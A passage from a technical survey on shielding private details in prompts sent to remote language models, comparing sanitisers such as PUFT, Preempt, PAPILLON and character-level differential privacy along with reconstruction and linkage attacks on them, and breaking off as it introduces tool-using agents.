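In June 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced DelegateCI-Bench, a benchmark that labels private details by whether the task needs them. They also trained a small model to rewrite prompts by the same rule. In their example, a person's peanut allergy matters when they ask for hiking snacks, but not when they ask for a Python script that renames files. A masker with fixed categories would treat the allergy the same way in both requests. PAPILLON's test set, PUPA, has a similar limitation, because it counts a listed detail as leaked whether or not the remote model needed it.

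### Contextual integrity reduced to two labels

The "CI" stands for contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It describes any flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the sender shares it). The table applies these parameters to two moments behind Joan Pickering's letter.

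| Parameter | Joan tells her colleague | The colleague sends the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Joan | The colleague |
| Recipient | The colleague | The remote model |
| Subject | Joan | Joan |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, presumably | Only if the task needs it |

Researchers had already applied the theory to assistants that pass a user's data to other parties. In an example from *AirGapAgent* (2024), an agent booking a restaurant may share the user's name and phone number, but no health information beyond allergies and dietary needs. Huang and colleagues apply a similar test to each span of an outgoing prompt. Essential spans are those the remote model needs for the task, and non-essential spans are sensitive but irrelevant to it. The test identifies two kinds of error: over-disclosure, which is sending a non-essential span, and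 over-removal, which is dropping an essential one.

Two labels are easy to measure, but they leave out much of the theory. If mentioning multiple sclerosis would improve the letter, the diagnosis counts as essential, even if Joan shared it in confidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real norms also depend on people's roles and purposes, and that their labels do not capture disputed cases.

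In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to tell a partner about their father's schizophrenia, and mentions being between jobs and using up their savings. The trained rewriter removed the job and the savings but kept the schizophrenia. Keeping it is probably right for the answer, but the father had no say in it. Replacing the diagnosis with "a serious mental illness" might have worked nearly as well, but the labels give no credit for protecting him.

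### PUFT, the version without training

*Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) had already described a tool, built at IBM Research, that sorts details this way. Huang and colleagues call it PUFT. A local model identifies the subject and the task, decides which details are essential, and rewrites the prompt to remove or blur the rest. The user can edit the rewrite or go back to the original. In one version the model judges details case by case, and in another it works from a list of types to protect.

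In one example, a user wanted job advice for a friend called Mark, who had just lost his job at Google and hoped to use his machine-learning and Python skills. PUFT turned this into a question about "someone" looking for a job using those skills. It did worse with a request for a rhyming Valentine's Day poem for the user's wife, Gili. The rewrite kept her name but dropped the request for rhymes and the mention of Valentine's Day. It still received a perfect privacy score, perhaps because the scoring model classed the name as essential.

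Ngong and colleagues asked 24 people to compare original prompts with PUFT's versions. About 76% preferred PUFT's versions, although the published percentages fit 21 responses better than 24. The participants judged the prompts, not the answers, so their preference is weak evidence that the tool is useful. In a test on 20 prompts, PUFT and Presidio both scored about 0.7 for privacy, while PUFT scored 1.0 for usefulness and Presidio scored 0.89.

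This work also produced the estimate that a quarter of shared ChatGPT conversations contain needless sensitive details. The judge, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, first flagged about 8,000 conversations, roughly 70%, as possible violations. Ngong and colleagues then kept only those in which the judge could identify the context and sort the details. The true share could therefore be well above a quarter, or below it if the judge was too strict.

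### Where the 3,167 samples come from

| Source | Samples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests | 1,872 | Invented requests across 11 subject areas and 20 kinds of task |
| WildChat | 345 | Real chatbot queries with unnecessary private details |
| Medical exam questions | 950 | Multiple-choice questions with unrelated private details added |

To create the synthetic requests, Huang and colleagues used software that first selected a task and a set of private details, and labelled which details were essential to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a natural request containing all of them. GPT-4o read the request without the labels and sorted the details into essential and non-essential. The researchers kept the request if GPT-4o's sorting largely matched the labels, which happened about 85% of the time.

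This gives consistent labels, but some of the rules are questionable. For translation and summarising, the software labels every private detail non-essential, yet Ngong and colleagues say that PUFT may not suit translation because the content has to stay intact. For letters and other messages, the software always labels a name essential, so by these labels a good rewrite of the request about Joan's letter would include her name. A rewriter trained on such labels may learn to send names that a simple masker could have hidden with almost no drawback.

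For the medical questions, GPT-4o marked the facts that decide the answer and then added private details that don't affect it. Only the added details count as leakage on this set. A patient's symptoms and history count as essential, so sending them is correct.

### Scoring a rewrite

During training, a rewrite y gets a score of −1 if it reveals any non-essential span. Otherwise its score is

R(y) = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − |y|/ℓ))

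The first factor rewards keeping essential spans. ρ is the share of them that the rewrite keeps, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the first few spans kept count more than later ones. The second factor discourages padding, but doesn't penalise a rewrite for being shorter than the target. |y| is the length of the rewrite, and ℓ is the target length, taken from a rewrite by a more capable model.

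A span of either kind counts as present if all its main words appear in the rewrite, or if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning exceeds 0.3.

Suppose a user writes: "I'm going hiking for three days to clear my head after my divorce. I'm allergic to peanuts. What snacks should I pack?" The essential spans are "hiking", "three days", "allergic to peanuts" and "snacks", and the non-essential one is "divorce". The table uses a target of 14 words and α = 0.5, both chosen for illustration, and leaves out the similarity test.

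| Rewrite | Essential spans kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What snacks should I pack for three days of hiking after my divorce? I'm allergic to peanuts. | 4 of 4 | −1 |
| What snacks should I pack for three days of hiking? | 3 of 4 | 0.87 |
| What snacks should I pack for three days of hiking? I'm allergic to peanuts. | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Leaving out the allergy lowers the score by only 0.13, because every essential span has the same weight. If the complete rewrite were 17 words long, its score would fall to 0.81, below that of the rewrite without the allergy. The local model could still remove the peanuts from the final answer, since it also reads the original request.

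Unlike PAPILLON's tuning formula and Hui and colleagues' reward in Privacy-R1, this reward never lets a better answer make up for a leak. But a rewrite that leaks five details scores no worse than one that leaks a single detail, so the reward does not discourage further leaks after the first.

The leak count can also miss some leaks, because Huang and colleagues ignore any non-essential span that shares words with an essential one. If a user asks about their own diabetes and mentions their sister's, the sister's diabetes might not be counted.

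### Training the rewriter

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight rewrites of each prompt, and the software scores them. It then calculates how far each score R is from the group's average:

advantage = (R − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Training makes rewrites with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the three snack requests were a whole group, their advantages would be about −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training would teach the model to avoid mentioning the divorce, but would reinforce omitting the allergy almost as strongly as including it. Once the model has stopped leaking, the scores differ only in essential spans and length, so including the allergy has a larger effect on the advantage.

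Huang and colleagues retrained the model twice, removing a different part of the reward each time to see what it did. Without the leak penalty, the model mostly learned to copy the prompt, and leaks on general requests (the synthetic and WildChat samples combined) rose from 8.0% of rewrites to 49.7%. Without the reward for essential spans, leaks fell to 3.3%, but the share of essential medical facts that survived fell from 71.0% to 29.9%. They did not try removing the length factor, which would have been worth testing because the snack example suggests that it could make the model drop useful facts.

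### Answer quality against the baselines

In the table, GPT-4o is the remote model and Llama 3.1 8B is the local model that writes the final answer, except in the Presidio set-up, which returns GPT-4o's answer directly. Leakage is the share of rewrites in which the span test finds at least one non-essential detail. Quality on general requests is the share of answers that a judge rated at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original request. On medical questions, it is the share of correct answers.

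| Method | General leakage | Medical leakage | General quality | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | all | all | 100% | 79.5% |
| Llama alone (local-only) | none | none | 87.2% | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 1.8% | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 46.7% | 92.2% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 28.5% | 92.7% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 4.2% | 94.3% | 66.7% |

The trained rewriter gave the best answers of any protected method. On medical questions, it recovered 6.0 of the 18.8 points between the two baselines, so it lost most of GPT-4o's advantage. On general requests, it leaked more often than PAPILLON or PUFT. PAPILLON's 3.0% leak rate is doubtful, however, because Huang and colleagues also report that PAPILLON leaked 4.6% of all non-essential details. Both figures could be right only if the few leaking prompts contained unusually many details and leaked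 nearly all of them.

Presidio did surprisingly well on the medical exam questions, leaking less often than the trained rewriter and keeping 95.3% of the essential facts, against the rewriter's 71.0%. Perhaps the details added to these questions were mostly names and dates, which Presidio is built to find. But on general requests, it let through at least one unnecessary detail nine times out of ten.

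PAPILLON's fall below the local-only baseline on medical questions happened with only one of the three local models.

| Local model | Alone | PAPILLON | PUFT | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47.3% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60.7% | 49.2% | 62.8% | 66.7% |

PAPILLON added almost 12 points with the 7B Qwen but lost 11.5 with Llama. Huang and colleagues blame its heavy paraphrasing for these uneven results, and its prompts did keep fewer of the essential facts with Llama (61.7%) than with the 7B Qwen (80.6%). But missing facts cannot be the whole explanation, because PUFT kept only 41.9% with Llama and still beat the local-only baseline. Llama may also have dropped its own correct answers when PAPILLON instructed it to use the remote reply.

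The trained rewriter's gains seem overstated for the smallest local model. Users would need to run the 3B rewriter as well as the 1.5B model that writes the answer. A device that can run both could instead have a 3B model answer alone, which would probably beat the 1.5B model's score. Huang and colleagues do not report that baseline. Presidio's 64.2% on medical questions is also well above the trained rewriter's 41.2% here.

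The rewriter also had the advantage of training on samples from the same benchmark, whereas Huang and colleagues used PAPILLON's original instructions and did not train PUFT. They do not report separate scores for the 345 real queries, which would have been the fairest comparison.

### Leaks that span matching misses

The 8.0% and 4.2% leakage figures come from the same span test that scored the rewriter during training, so they measure what it was trained to do. GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the other sanitisers' prompts, found at least one of four kinds of leak in 68.4% of the rewriter's prompts.

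| Method | Verbatim | Paraphrased | Inferable | Combined clues | At least one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 51.8% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 34.6% | 86.2% |
| PAPILLON | 15.8% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 50.8% | 76.4% |
| PUFT | 21.0% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 39.2% | 70.4% |
| Trained rewriter | 23.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 39.6% | 68.4% |

Combined clues are details that reveal little on their own but together could single someone out. They account for more than half of the trained rewriter's flagged prompts. The span test cannot detect them, because it checks one detail at a time.

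Combined clues do not explain the whole difference. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, found verbatim leaks in 23.0% of the rewrites, three to five times the rate from the span test, which should also catch verbatim leaks. One reason may be that the span test covers only listed details, whereas the judge could flag anything sensitive. It may have flagged diagnoses that the task needed, in which case 68.4% would overstate unnecessary disclosure. Huang and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels against human labels.

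They also claim that their rewriter had the lowest rate of severe leaks (verbatim plus paraphrased), but their figures contradict this. Adding the two columns gives 20.0% for PAPILLON, 23.4% for PUFT, 25.2% for the trained rewriter and 54.4% for Presidio. Some prompts may contain both kinds of leak, so the totals could be a little lower, but the rewriter's would still be at least 23.0%, above PAPILLON's maximum of 20.0%.

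The PUFT row also contains an error. The rates for its four kinds of leak add up to 70.1%, less than the 70.4% of prompts with at least one. The sum should be well above 70.4%, since 6.9% of the prompts supposedly had two or more kinds. The two-point lead over PUFT in the last column therefore means little.

GPT-4o-mini also scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for usefulness and for the risk of identifying someone. Only 11.2% of the trained rewriter's prompts scored above 0.7 for usefulness with a risk of 0.5 or less, compared with 14.8% of Presidio's. But more of Presidio's prompts were both risky and unhelpful (9.0%, against 3.6% of the trained rewriter's).

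Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, used emergency-department records to measure how far combined clues could narrow down a patient's identity. A local model handled each case and consulted remote models acting as specialists. An attacker model then extracted facts such as age, sex, vital signs and symptoms from the outgoing messages, and software counted how many of the 205,504 real patients in the database matched those facts.

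With ordinary delegation and Gemma 4 12B as the local model, an attacker who linked each patient's visits could narrow 92% of patients down to ten or fewer possible people. Linking helps the attacker because each visit rules out different people. If 300 patients match the first visit and 200 match the second, perhaps only five match both. With Granite 4.2 8B as the local model, PAPILLON and ordinary delegation both left at least 91% of patients this exposed.

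The attacker in these tests could search the patient database, which a chatbot provider normally cannot. But a hospital insider or a data breach could supply those records, and the tests show that removing names may achieve little. Wang and colleagues then trained the local model with a penalty that grew as fewer patients matched its messages. With Gemma, the attacker could not narrow any patient down to ten or fewer candidates, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with ordinary delegation. Training can apparently reduce how much clues reveal in combination, if the reward measures this.

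### Invented private details

Rewriters can also add sensitive details that were never in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini found such additions in 6.6% of the trained rewriter's prompts and 9.2% of PAPILLON's. In a medical question about a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running, the rewrite added that the child had been playing with "a pet Chihuahua".

Pet ownership is one of the 30 kinds of private detail in the benchmark, which may be why the rewriter mentioned pets. The same rewrite left out the child's recovery and added that there had been no previous episodes. Huang and colleagues say that it kept all the evidence needed for the diagnosis, but a doctor might well want to know that the child recovered. An invented detail reveals nothing true about the user, but it can change the answer, and a provider that keeps the prompt may record it as a fact.

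### When private details improve an answer

The essential and non-essential labels assume that someone can tell in advance which details an answer needs. Liu, Xie and colleagues tested this assumption in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (September 2026) by removing details from 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each prompt with and without a given statement, and a model trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the answers. The table gives some of the average changes in score after a statement was removed.

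| Detail removed | Kind of request | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | Carrying out a task | −14.25 |
| Health | Personal conversation or support | −5.78 |
| Social ties | Personal conversation or support | −2.07 |
| Health | Carrying out a task | +0.19 |
| Money | Looking up information | +0.56 |

The results support the idea behind the peanut example, since the value of a detail varied greatly with the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details can distract the model, which would explain the small gains, but those gains are so close to zero that the details may have made no difference.

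Some of the averages must also be based on very few examples. In Liu and colleagues' full collection, about 3% of sensitive statements concern health and about 18% of prompts ask the model to carry out a task. If the 384 prompts have similar proportions, the +0.19 is based on only about ten statements.

Replacing a detail with a false one could be much worse than removing it. In requests to carry out a task, replacing health details scored 14.04 points lower than removing them, presumably because the false condition led the model to solve the wrong problem, as would happen if Joan's letter mentioned arthritis. In personal conversations, replacing health details scored 1.64 points higher than removing them, perhaps because the model could still give a sympathetic reply to the false condition.

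Details also affected each other. Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing the effect of removing two statements together with the sum of their separate effects:

I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

ΔR is the change in score. If removing A lowers the score by 2 points, removing B lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 10, then I = −10 − (−5) = −5. Together, the two statements contribute 5 points more than the sum of their separate contributions. Health details and personal interests showed this pattern, with an average I of −6.05. One often explained the other, as when an illness leads someone to take up a new hobby.

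A positive value can mean that the two statements overlap. Social details and daily habits averaged +4.14. If a prompt says that the user is a student and spends the day studying, removing only one statement does little to change the answer or protect the user. A system that labels each span separately would miss this overlap.

Liu and colleagues used these findings to train Veilmind-4B, a local model that decides whether to keep, remove or replace each detail. It has one mode that favours privacy and another that favours answer quality. In the table, quality is the share of answers that a judge rated at least comparable to the original prompt's answer. The other columns give the share of sensitive statements that remained in the outgoing prompt.

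| Method | Quality, 200 checked prompts | Details sent | Quality, PUPA | Details sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFT, judging each detail | 48.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% |
| PAPILLON, tuned | 24.0% | 32.3% | 24.9% | 2.8% |
| Veilmind, privacy mode | 66.0% | 40.5% | 58.1% | 14.8% |
| Veilmind, quality mode | 87.0% | 72.8% | 77.1% | 49.1% |

Veilmind's answers were much better than those of the older methods, but on PUPA it also sent more private details in both modes. Liu and colleagues do not report how well a 4B model answers alone, so the gain from consulting the remote model is unknown. PAPILLON's quality on PUPA was 85.5% in its original evaluation and 24.9% here, so the two tests can hardly be measuring the same thing. PUFT's leakage also depends heavily on how leakage is defined. Huang and colleagues ignored details the task needed and found leakage in 5.1% of general prompts with Llama,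 whereas Liu and colleagues counted every sensitive statement.

A poor answer can also get high scores. One user asked for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind changed this to a request for the most interesting way to travel from a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy, and the remote model suggested a night ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The local model put the real cities back but dropped the ferry, so the final route crossed the Adriatic "by car". The judge gave the answer full marks for both privacy and quality.

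## Preempt: encryption and random noise as formal guarantees

None of the rewriters described so far comes with a proof of what it hides. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one for values that are sensitive on their own, such as names, card numbers, ages and sums of money. Their system, Preempt, runs on the user's device or an employer's server and changes only those values in the prompt.

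### A card number and a salary

Preempt first uses a local model to find the sensitive values in a prompt and label each with a type. It then encrypts values if only their format affects the answer, and adds random noise to those whose size matters.

Suppose a user types: "My card 4000 1234 5678 9010 was charged twice for one hotel stay. I earn $62,000 a year. Write to the bank for me, and tell me how much to keep in an emergency fund." The card number and the salary would go through these stages (the outputs are invented).

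| Stage | Card number | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 4000 1234 5678 9010 | $62,000 |
| Sanitised prompt | 7316 0942 8875 2603 | $60,000 |
| Remote model's answer | A letter quoting 7316 0942 8875 2603 | A fund of $15,000 (three months' pay) |
| After restoration | A letter quoting 4000 1234 5678 9010 | A fund of $15,000 |

Format-preserving encryption turns the card number into another 16-digit number, whereas ordinary encryption would turn it into random-looking bytes. The device can recover the original with a secret key. Keeping the format helped GPT-4 answer correctly. On 31 invented look-up questions, it got every answer right with format-preserving encryption, compared with 71% with ordinary encryption and 77% with random values of the wrong length.

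The salary stays slightly wrong because Preempt does not record the noise it adds. The correct fund would be $15,500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues avoided this kind of error by having the remote model write a program, which they then ran on the real numbers.

Preempt needs only the key to restore encrypted values, so unlike PromptGraph it does not keep a table of placeholders. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to avoid stored tables because they are sensitive and make it harder to honour requests to delete data. But the same key always turns a given card number into the same false one, so a provider could tell that two prompts involve the same card. Restoration can also go wrong if the remote model adds a value of its own. If its letter included the bank's phone number, the device would try to decrypt it and produce a wrong number, unless the user supplied the original prompt for comparison.

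To encrypt a name, the software first converts it to a six-digit number by looking up the first name and surname in two lists of 1,000. It then encrypts that number, and the result points to a new name. If a name is missing from the lists, the software puts it in the last position. The device presumably has to remember such a name to restore it, which weakens the claim that it stores nothing.

Adding noise separately to linked values, such as a monthly and an annual salary in the same prompt, would make them inconsistent. The user can supply a rule linking the two, and Preempt then adds noise to the monthly salary and multiplies the result by 12 to get the annual one.

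### Differential privacy and distance

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about the input. In the version for one person's data, a random procedure M meets the definition if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

With ε = 1, no output can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely from one input as from another. This is too strict for a salary, because $62,000 would have to yield each noisy figure at least 37% as often as $200,000 does, and the remote model could learn almost nothing from the result.

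Preempt uses a looser version, metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance d between the two inputs:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

To meet it, the software picks each possible output i with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2), so values near the true value x are most likely. If salaries go up in steps of $1,000 and ε = 1, the software sends the true $62,000 about 24% of the time. The figure it sends is within $2,000 of the true salary 72% of the time and within $5,000 of it 94% of the time.

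The limit is still 2.7 for salaries $1,000 apart, but it rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for salaries $10,000 apart, which gives almost no protection. The provider therefore learns roughly what the user earns but not the exact figure. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because they consider an exact age or income more sensitive than a rough one.

The value of ε means little without the step size. If each step were one dollar, the same ε would change the salary by only a few dollars.

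Preempt divides ε equally among the noisy values in a prompt, but uses the full ε again for the next prompt. A user who mentions the same salary in 25 prompts would send 25 different noisy figures, which the provider could average. In the example above, the average would be within $1,000 of the true salary about 90% of the time.

### What the proof covers

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy with a game. An adversary chooses two prompts that differ only in their sensitive values. Preempt sanitises one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. The adversary's advantage is

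2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

The advantage is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The main theorem bounds the advantage at e^(lε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest difference between corresponding noisy values in the two prompts. Since e^(lε) is never less than 1 and the advantage can never be more than 1, the theorem doesn't limit the advantage any further.

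Other parts of the analysis do limit the adversary's advantage, which is negligible for encrypted values as long as the encryption is secure. For noisy values, a separate theorem shows that the procedure satisfies metric differential privacy, which implies a limit on the advantage. With ε = 1 and two salaries $1,000 apart, the advantage is at most (e − 1) ÷ (e + 1) = 0.46, so the adversary guesses correctly at most 73% of the time. With salaries $10,000 apart, the limit on correct guesses is above 99.9%.

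All of this, including the proof, applies only to values that the detector finds. In the main tests, it found 96% to 97% of the names, ages and sums of money in single sentences, and 92% of the characters' names in longer texts. The rest went to the remote model unchanged.

The proof also doesn't cover information revealed by the wording of a prompt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which contains no value to encrypt. In the request for Joan Pickering's letter, Preempt would replace her name but still send the mention of her multiple sclerosis, and her job and office might still identify her.

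### Answer quality

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested translation on news sentences, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation matches a reference. The table gives the English-to-German results. The last column shows results for OPUS-MT, a specialised translation model that can run offline.

| Sensitive value | GPT-4o, original text | GPT-4o with Preempt | GPT-4o with PAPILLON | OPUS-MT, original text |
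|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Ages | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 | 0.294 |
| Money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.238 |

Preempt reduced translation quality very little, partly because the researchers looked up the replaced names and sums when restoring them, instead of relying on the detector to find them in the German text, where it was less accurate. PAPILLON did much worse, but it writes a new request, which makes it poorly suited to translating an exact sentence.

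OPUS-MT scored higher than GPT-4o in every row, even though GPT-4o had the original text. The samples are small, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the reference's wording. Still, a user with these sentences could have translated them offline with OPUS-MT and sent nothing to a provider.

In the second task, models answered questions about book and film summaries in which the characters' names were encrypted. GPT-4o's answers had a similarity score of 0.934 with its answers to the original text, compared with 0.854 for PAPILLON. A local model might have been enough here too. Against the correct answers, Llama 3 8B scored 0.514 on the encrypted summaries and GPT-4o scored 0.510, although Gemini 1.5 reached 0.722. The correct answers were only a few words long, so these scores may partly reflect how briefly each model replied.

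Preempt also answered every invented question about customers' orders and card balances correctly. Questions that required calculation were harder. On a set of questions about company financial reports, the researchers added noise to every number except the years.

| ε | Median error in GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| Original numbers | 0% |

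A 4% error might not matter in advice about savings, but it would in a tax return. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also found fewer very large errors with noise than without, and suggest that noise can steady the model. But a quarter of the answers to the original prompts were off by a factor of more than 12, which looks more like confusion over units or scoring than bad arithmetic.

### Noise on every word

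Preempt adds noise to a few numbers in the prompt, whereas older methods add it to words throughout the text and so do not need to decide which details are private. A typical older method represents each word as a list of numbers, adds noise to the list, and replaces the word with the one whose list is closest to the result.

The ε values of the words add up. A 200-word text with ε = 1 per word has a total of 200, and e²⁰⁰ is so large that the limit on the whole text rules out almost nothing. Keeping the total at 1 would leave each word an ε of 0.005, and the software would choose replacements almost at random. Random errors largely cancel out in a survey of thousands of people, but a prompt is a single text, and one wrong word can change what the user is asking for.

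*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an email about weekend plans. With ε = 1 per word, one method changed "talked to karen" to "tabloid collingwood mules". With ε = 20, much of the email was readable, but so were the names Karen, David and Nina. Students in the Adanonymizer study found text like this slow to repair when they used a word-replacement method.

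### Reconstructing the original text

Sanitised text can also reveal more than it seems to, because the surviving words are clues to the missing ones. In August 2025, Meisenbacher and colleagues tested whether language models could use those clues to undo the noise in 17,295 Yelp reviews, 709 posts from a mental health forum and 12,283 emails from the energy company Enron. They added noise with four methods, using an ε per word of between 0.1 and 20 depending on the method. At each setting, every text in a dataset got the same total ε, which ranged from 20 to 4,172 for the reviews.

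The attacker knows the method and the value of ε, and has a few similar texts. It sanitises three of them, shows a language model the before and after versions, and asks the model to restore the target text. The models used were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

Meisenbacher and colleagues measured recovery by similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, rather than by the number of words restored. The results varied greatly. On reviews sanitised with the SanText method at ε = 1, GPT-4o-mini raised similarity from 0.42 to 0.62. With CMP, the method that produced the mules, similarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.24 at ε = 1 and from 0.71 to 0.76 at ε = 20. On the emails, similarity hardly changed.

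Similarity can rise without the model recovering anything specific. On the forum posts with CMP at ε = 1, Llama raised similarity from 0.08 to 0.41, but its versions were no easier to match to the right originals. It may simply have written plausible posts about mental health.

The researchers also measured how often two classifiers could identify a text's author. One was trained on ordinary text, and the other on text treated the same way as the target text. The table gives the results for the emails, with GPT-4o-mini doing the reconstruction. On the original emails, the first classifier was right 38.0% of the time.

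| Method and ε per word | Trained on ordinary text: before → after reconstruction | Trained on treated text: before → after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| CMP, 1 | 7.0% → 9.9% | 20.9% → 12.7% |
| CMP, 10 | 11.9% → 23.1% | 28.4% → 25.5% |
| CMP, 20 | 14.7% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |
| 1-Diffractor, 0.1 | 8.7% → 29.2% | 26.6% → 24.5% |

Reconstruction helps an attacker who can train only on ordinary text. But in all the CMP rows, an attacker who trained on sanitised text and did no reconstruction did even better.

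Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore propose reconstruction as a defence. The user sanitises the text with a low ε, has a language model rewrite it as fluent prose, and releases only that version. The formal guarantee still holds, because processing that uses only the sanitised text cannot weaken it. With CMP at ε = 1, the better of the two classifiers' scores on the emails falls from 20.9% to 12.7%. On the reviews, the score of the classifier trained on treated text falls from 73.5% to 25.6%. With 1-Diffractor, however, the defence slightly helps the attacker, whose best score on the emails rises from 26.6% to 29.2%.

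This defence suits someone releasing a dataset better than someone sending a prompt. At ε = 1, GPT-4o-mini turned the email about weekend plans into a fluent passage about guests at a "prosciutto party". A remote model given that passage would give a sensible answer to a request the user never made. Even for datasets, the loss can be large. When another classifier sorted the forum posts by condition, reconstruction with the same method and ε lowered its score from 63.4% to 53.5%.

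The models may also have seen these public texts during training, as Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge. If so, they could be recalling some of the text they appear to reconstruct.

### Noise on every character

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, add the noise to letters instead. Their software either keeps each character or replaces it with a random one from the other 93 printable characters. The chance of keeping it is

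e^ε ÷ (93 + e^ε)

The remote model then corrects what it can and carries out the task. It is meant to recover ordinary words, as people do when reading bad typing, but not unusual names or phone numbers. The device does not have to detect anything or run a language model.

The researchers tested this in March 2026 on medical records and Enron emails, asking for a summary of each. The table gives the share of words that GPT-4o-mini restored exactly in the medical records. "Identifiers" are words the dataset marks as personal, such as names, places and record numbers.

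| ε per character | Characters kept | Other words restored | Identifiers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 92% | 92.5% | 74.1% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend ε = 5.5 for GPT-4o-mini. At that setting, summaries of the noisy records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The model restored identifiers at close to the rate chance predicts for random strings of characters, so it gained little from context. A second attempt raised the rate only from 17.9% to 19.3%. At similar levels of protection, summaries generally stayed closer to the originals than they did with word-level noise.

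The formal guarantee provides little protection here. For a six-letter word, the separate limits add up to ε = 33, which allows one word to be about 200 trillion times as likely as another to produce a given output. In practice, a name is protected by how hard it is to guess. At ε = 5.5, a six-letter name has a 14% chance of passing through unchanged.

A medical record in this test has 22 identifiers on average. If the model restores each with a probability of 17.9%, it will recover about four per record, and at least one in almost every record. Repeated words are easier to recover because the software adds fresh noise each time they appear. If a six-letter name appears three times, an attacker who takes the most common character in each position would recover it about 43% of the time.

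The device also has no step for putting the right names back, so a name the remote model guesses wrongly can end up in the summary.

### Private facts in common words

Many private facts are expressed in ordinary words, which this method is designed to let the remote model read. Batan Arachchige and colleagues give the example "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr", which a reader can easily restore to "Please call a doctor". They treat only personal identifiers as sensitive, so a restored diagnosis would count in the table as a success for answer quality.

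If the scheme were applied to Joan's letter at ε = 5.5, "multiple sclerosis" would keep about 12 of its 17 letters and might arrive as "mu%tipXe sc&erosQs". The remote model would almost certainly recognise the illness from that and the nearby words about reduced hours. "Pickering" would keep six or seven of its nine letters, with only about a 6% chance of all nine surviving, and the model might well guess another surname. The scheme would therefore probably hide Joan's surname and reveal her illness, much as a masker with fixed categories would.

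Batan Arachchige and colleagues don't claim to cover such cases, and they regard weaker protection for common words as desirable because it keeps the prompt useful. However, they found no consistent link between a word's frequency and how often the model restored it, and concluded that context matters more. A rare word may therefore be easy to restore if the rest of the sentence leaves few possibilities. For example, a model might restore the name of an uncommon drug when the prompt describes the disease it treats.

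Even the protection for names depends on what other information the attacker has. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a patient list or staff directory would narrow the possibilities. With six or seven letters of "Pickering" still in their original positions, a directory of the Leeds office would probably be enough to identify her.

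## PAAC: agents that call tools with private values

Most of the systems described so far sanitise a prompt once and get back one answer. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as looking up a record or sending an email, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, first released May 2026) describes a system for agents in which a remote model plans the actions and a local model helps keep private values from it.

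### Exact values and unexpected records

Suppose someone asks an agent to change their colleague Joan Pickering's hours in the payroll system and then email her. If the device has replaced her name with "a colleague", the payroll system cannot look her up, and a false name would bring up the wrong record or none. So the device has to put the real name back before every tool call, as well as in the final answer.

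The payroll system then returns Joan's record, which might contain her salary, home address and sick leave. The user typed none of this, so a sanitiser that checks only the original prompt would miss it. An ordinary cloud agent would receive the whole record because it needs the result to plan its next step.

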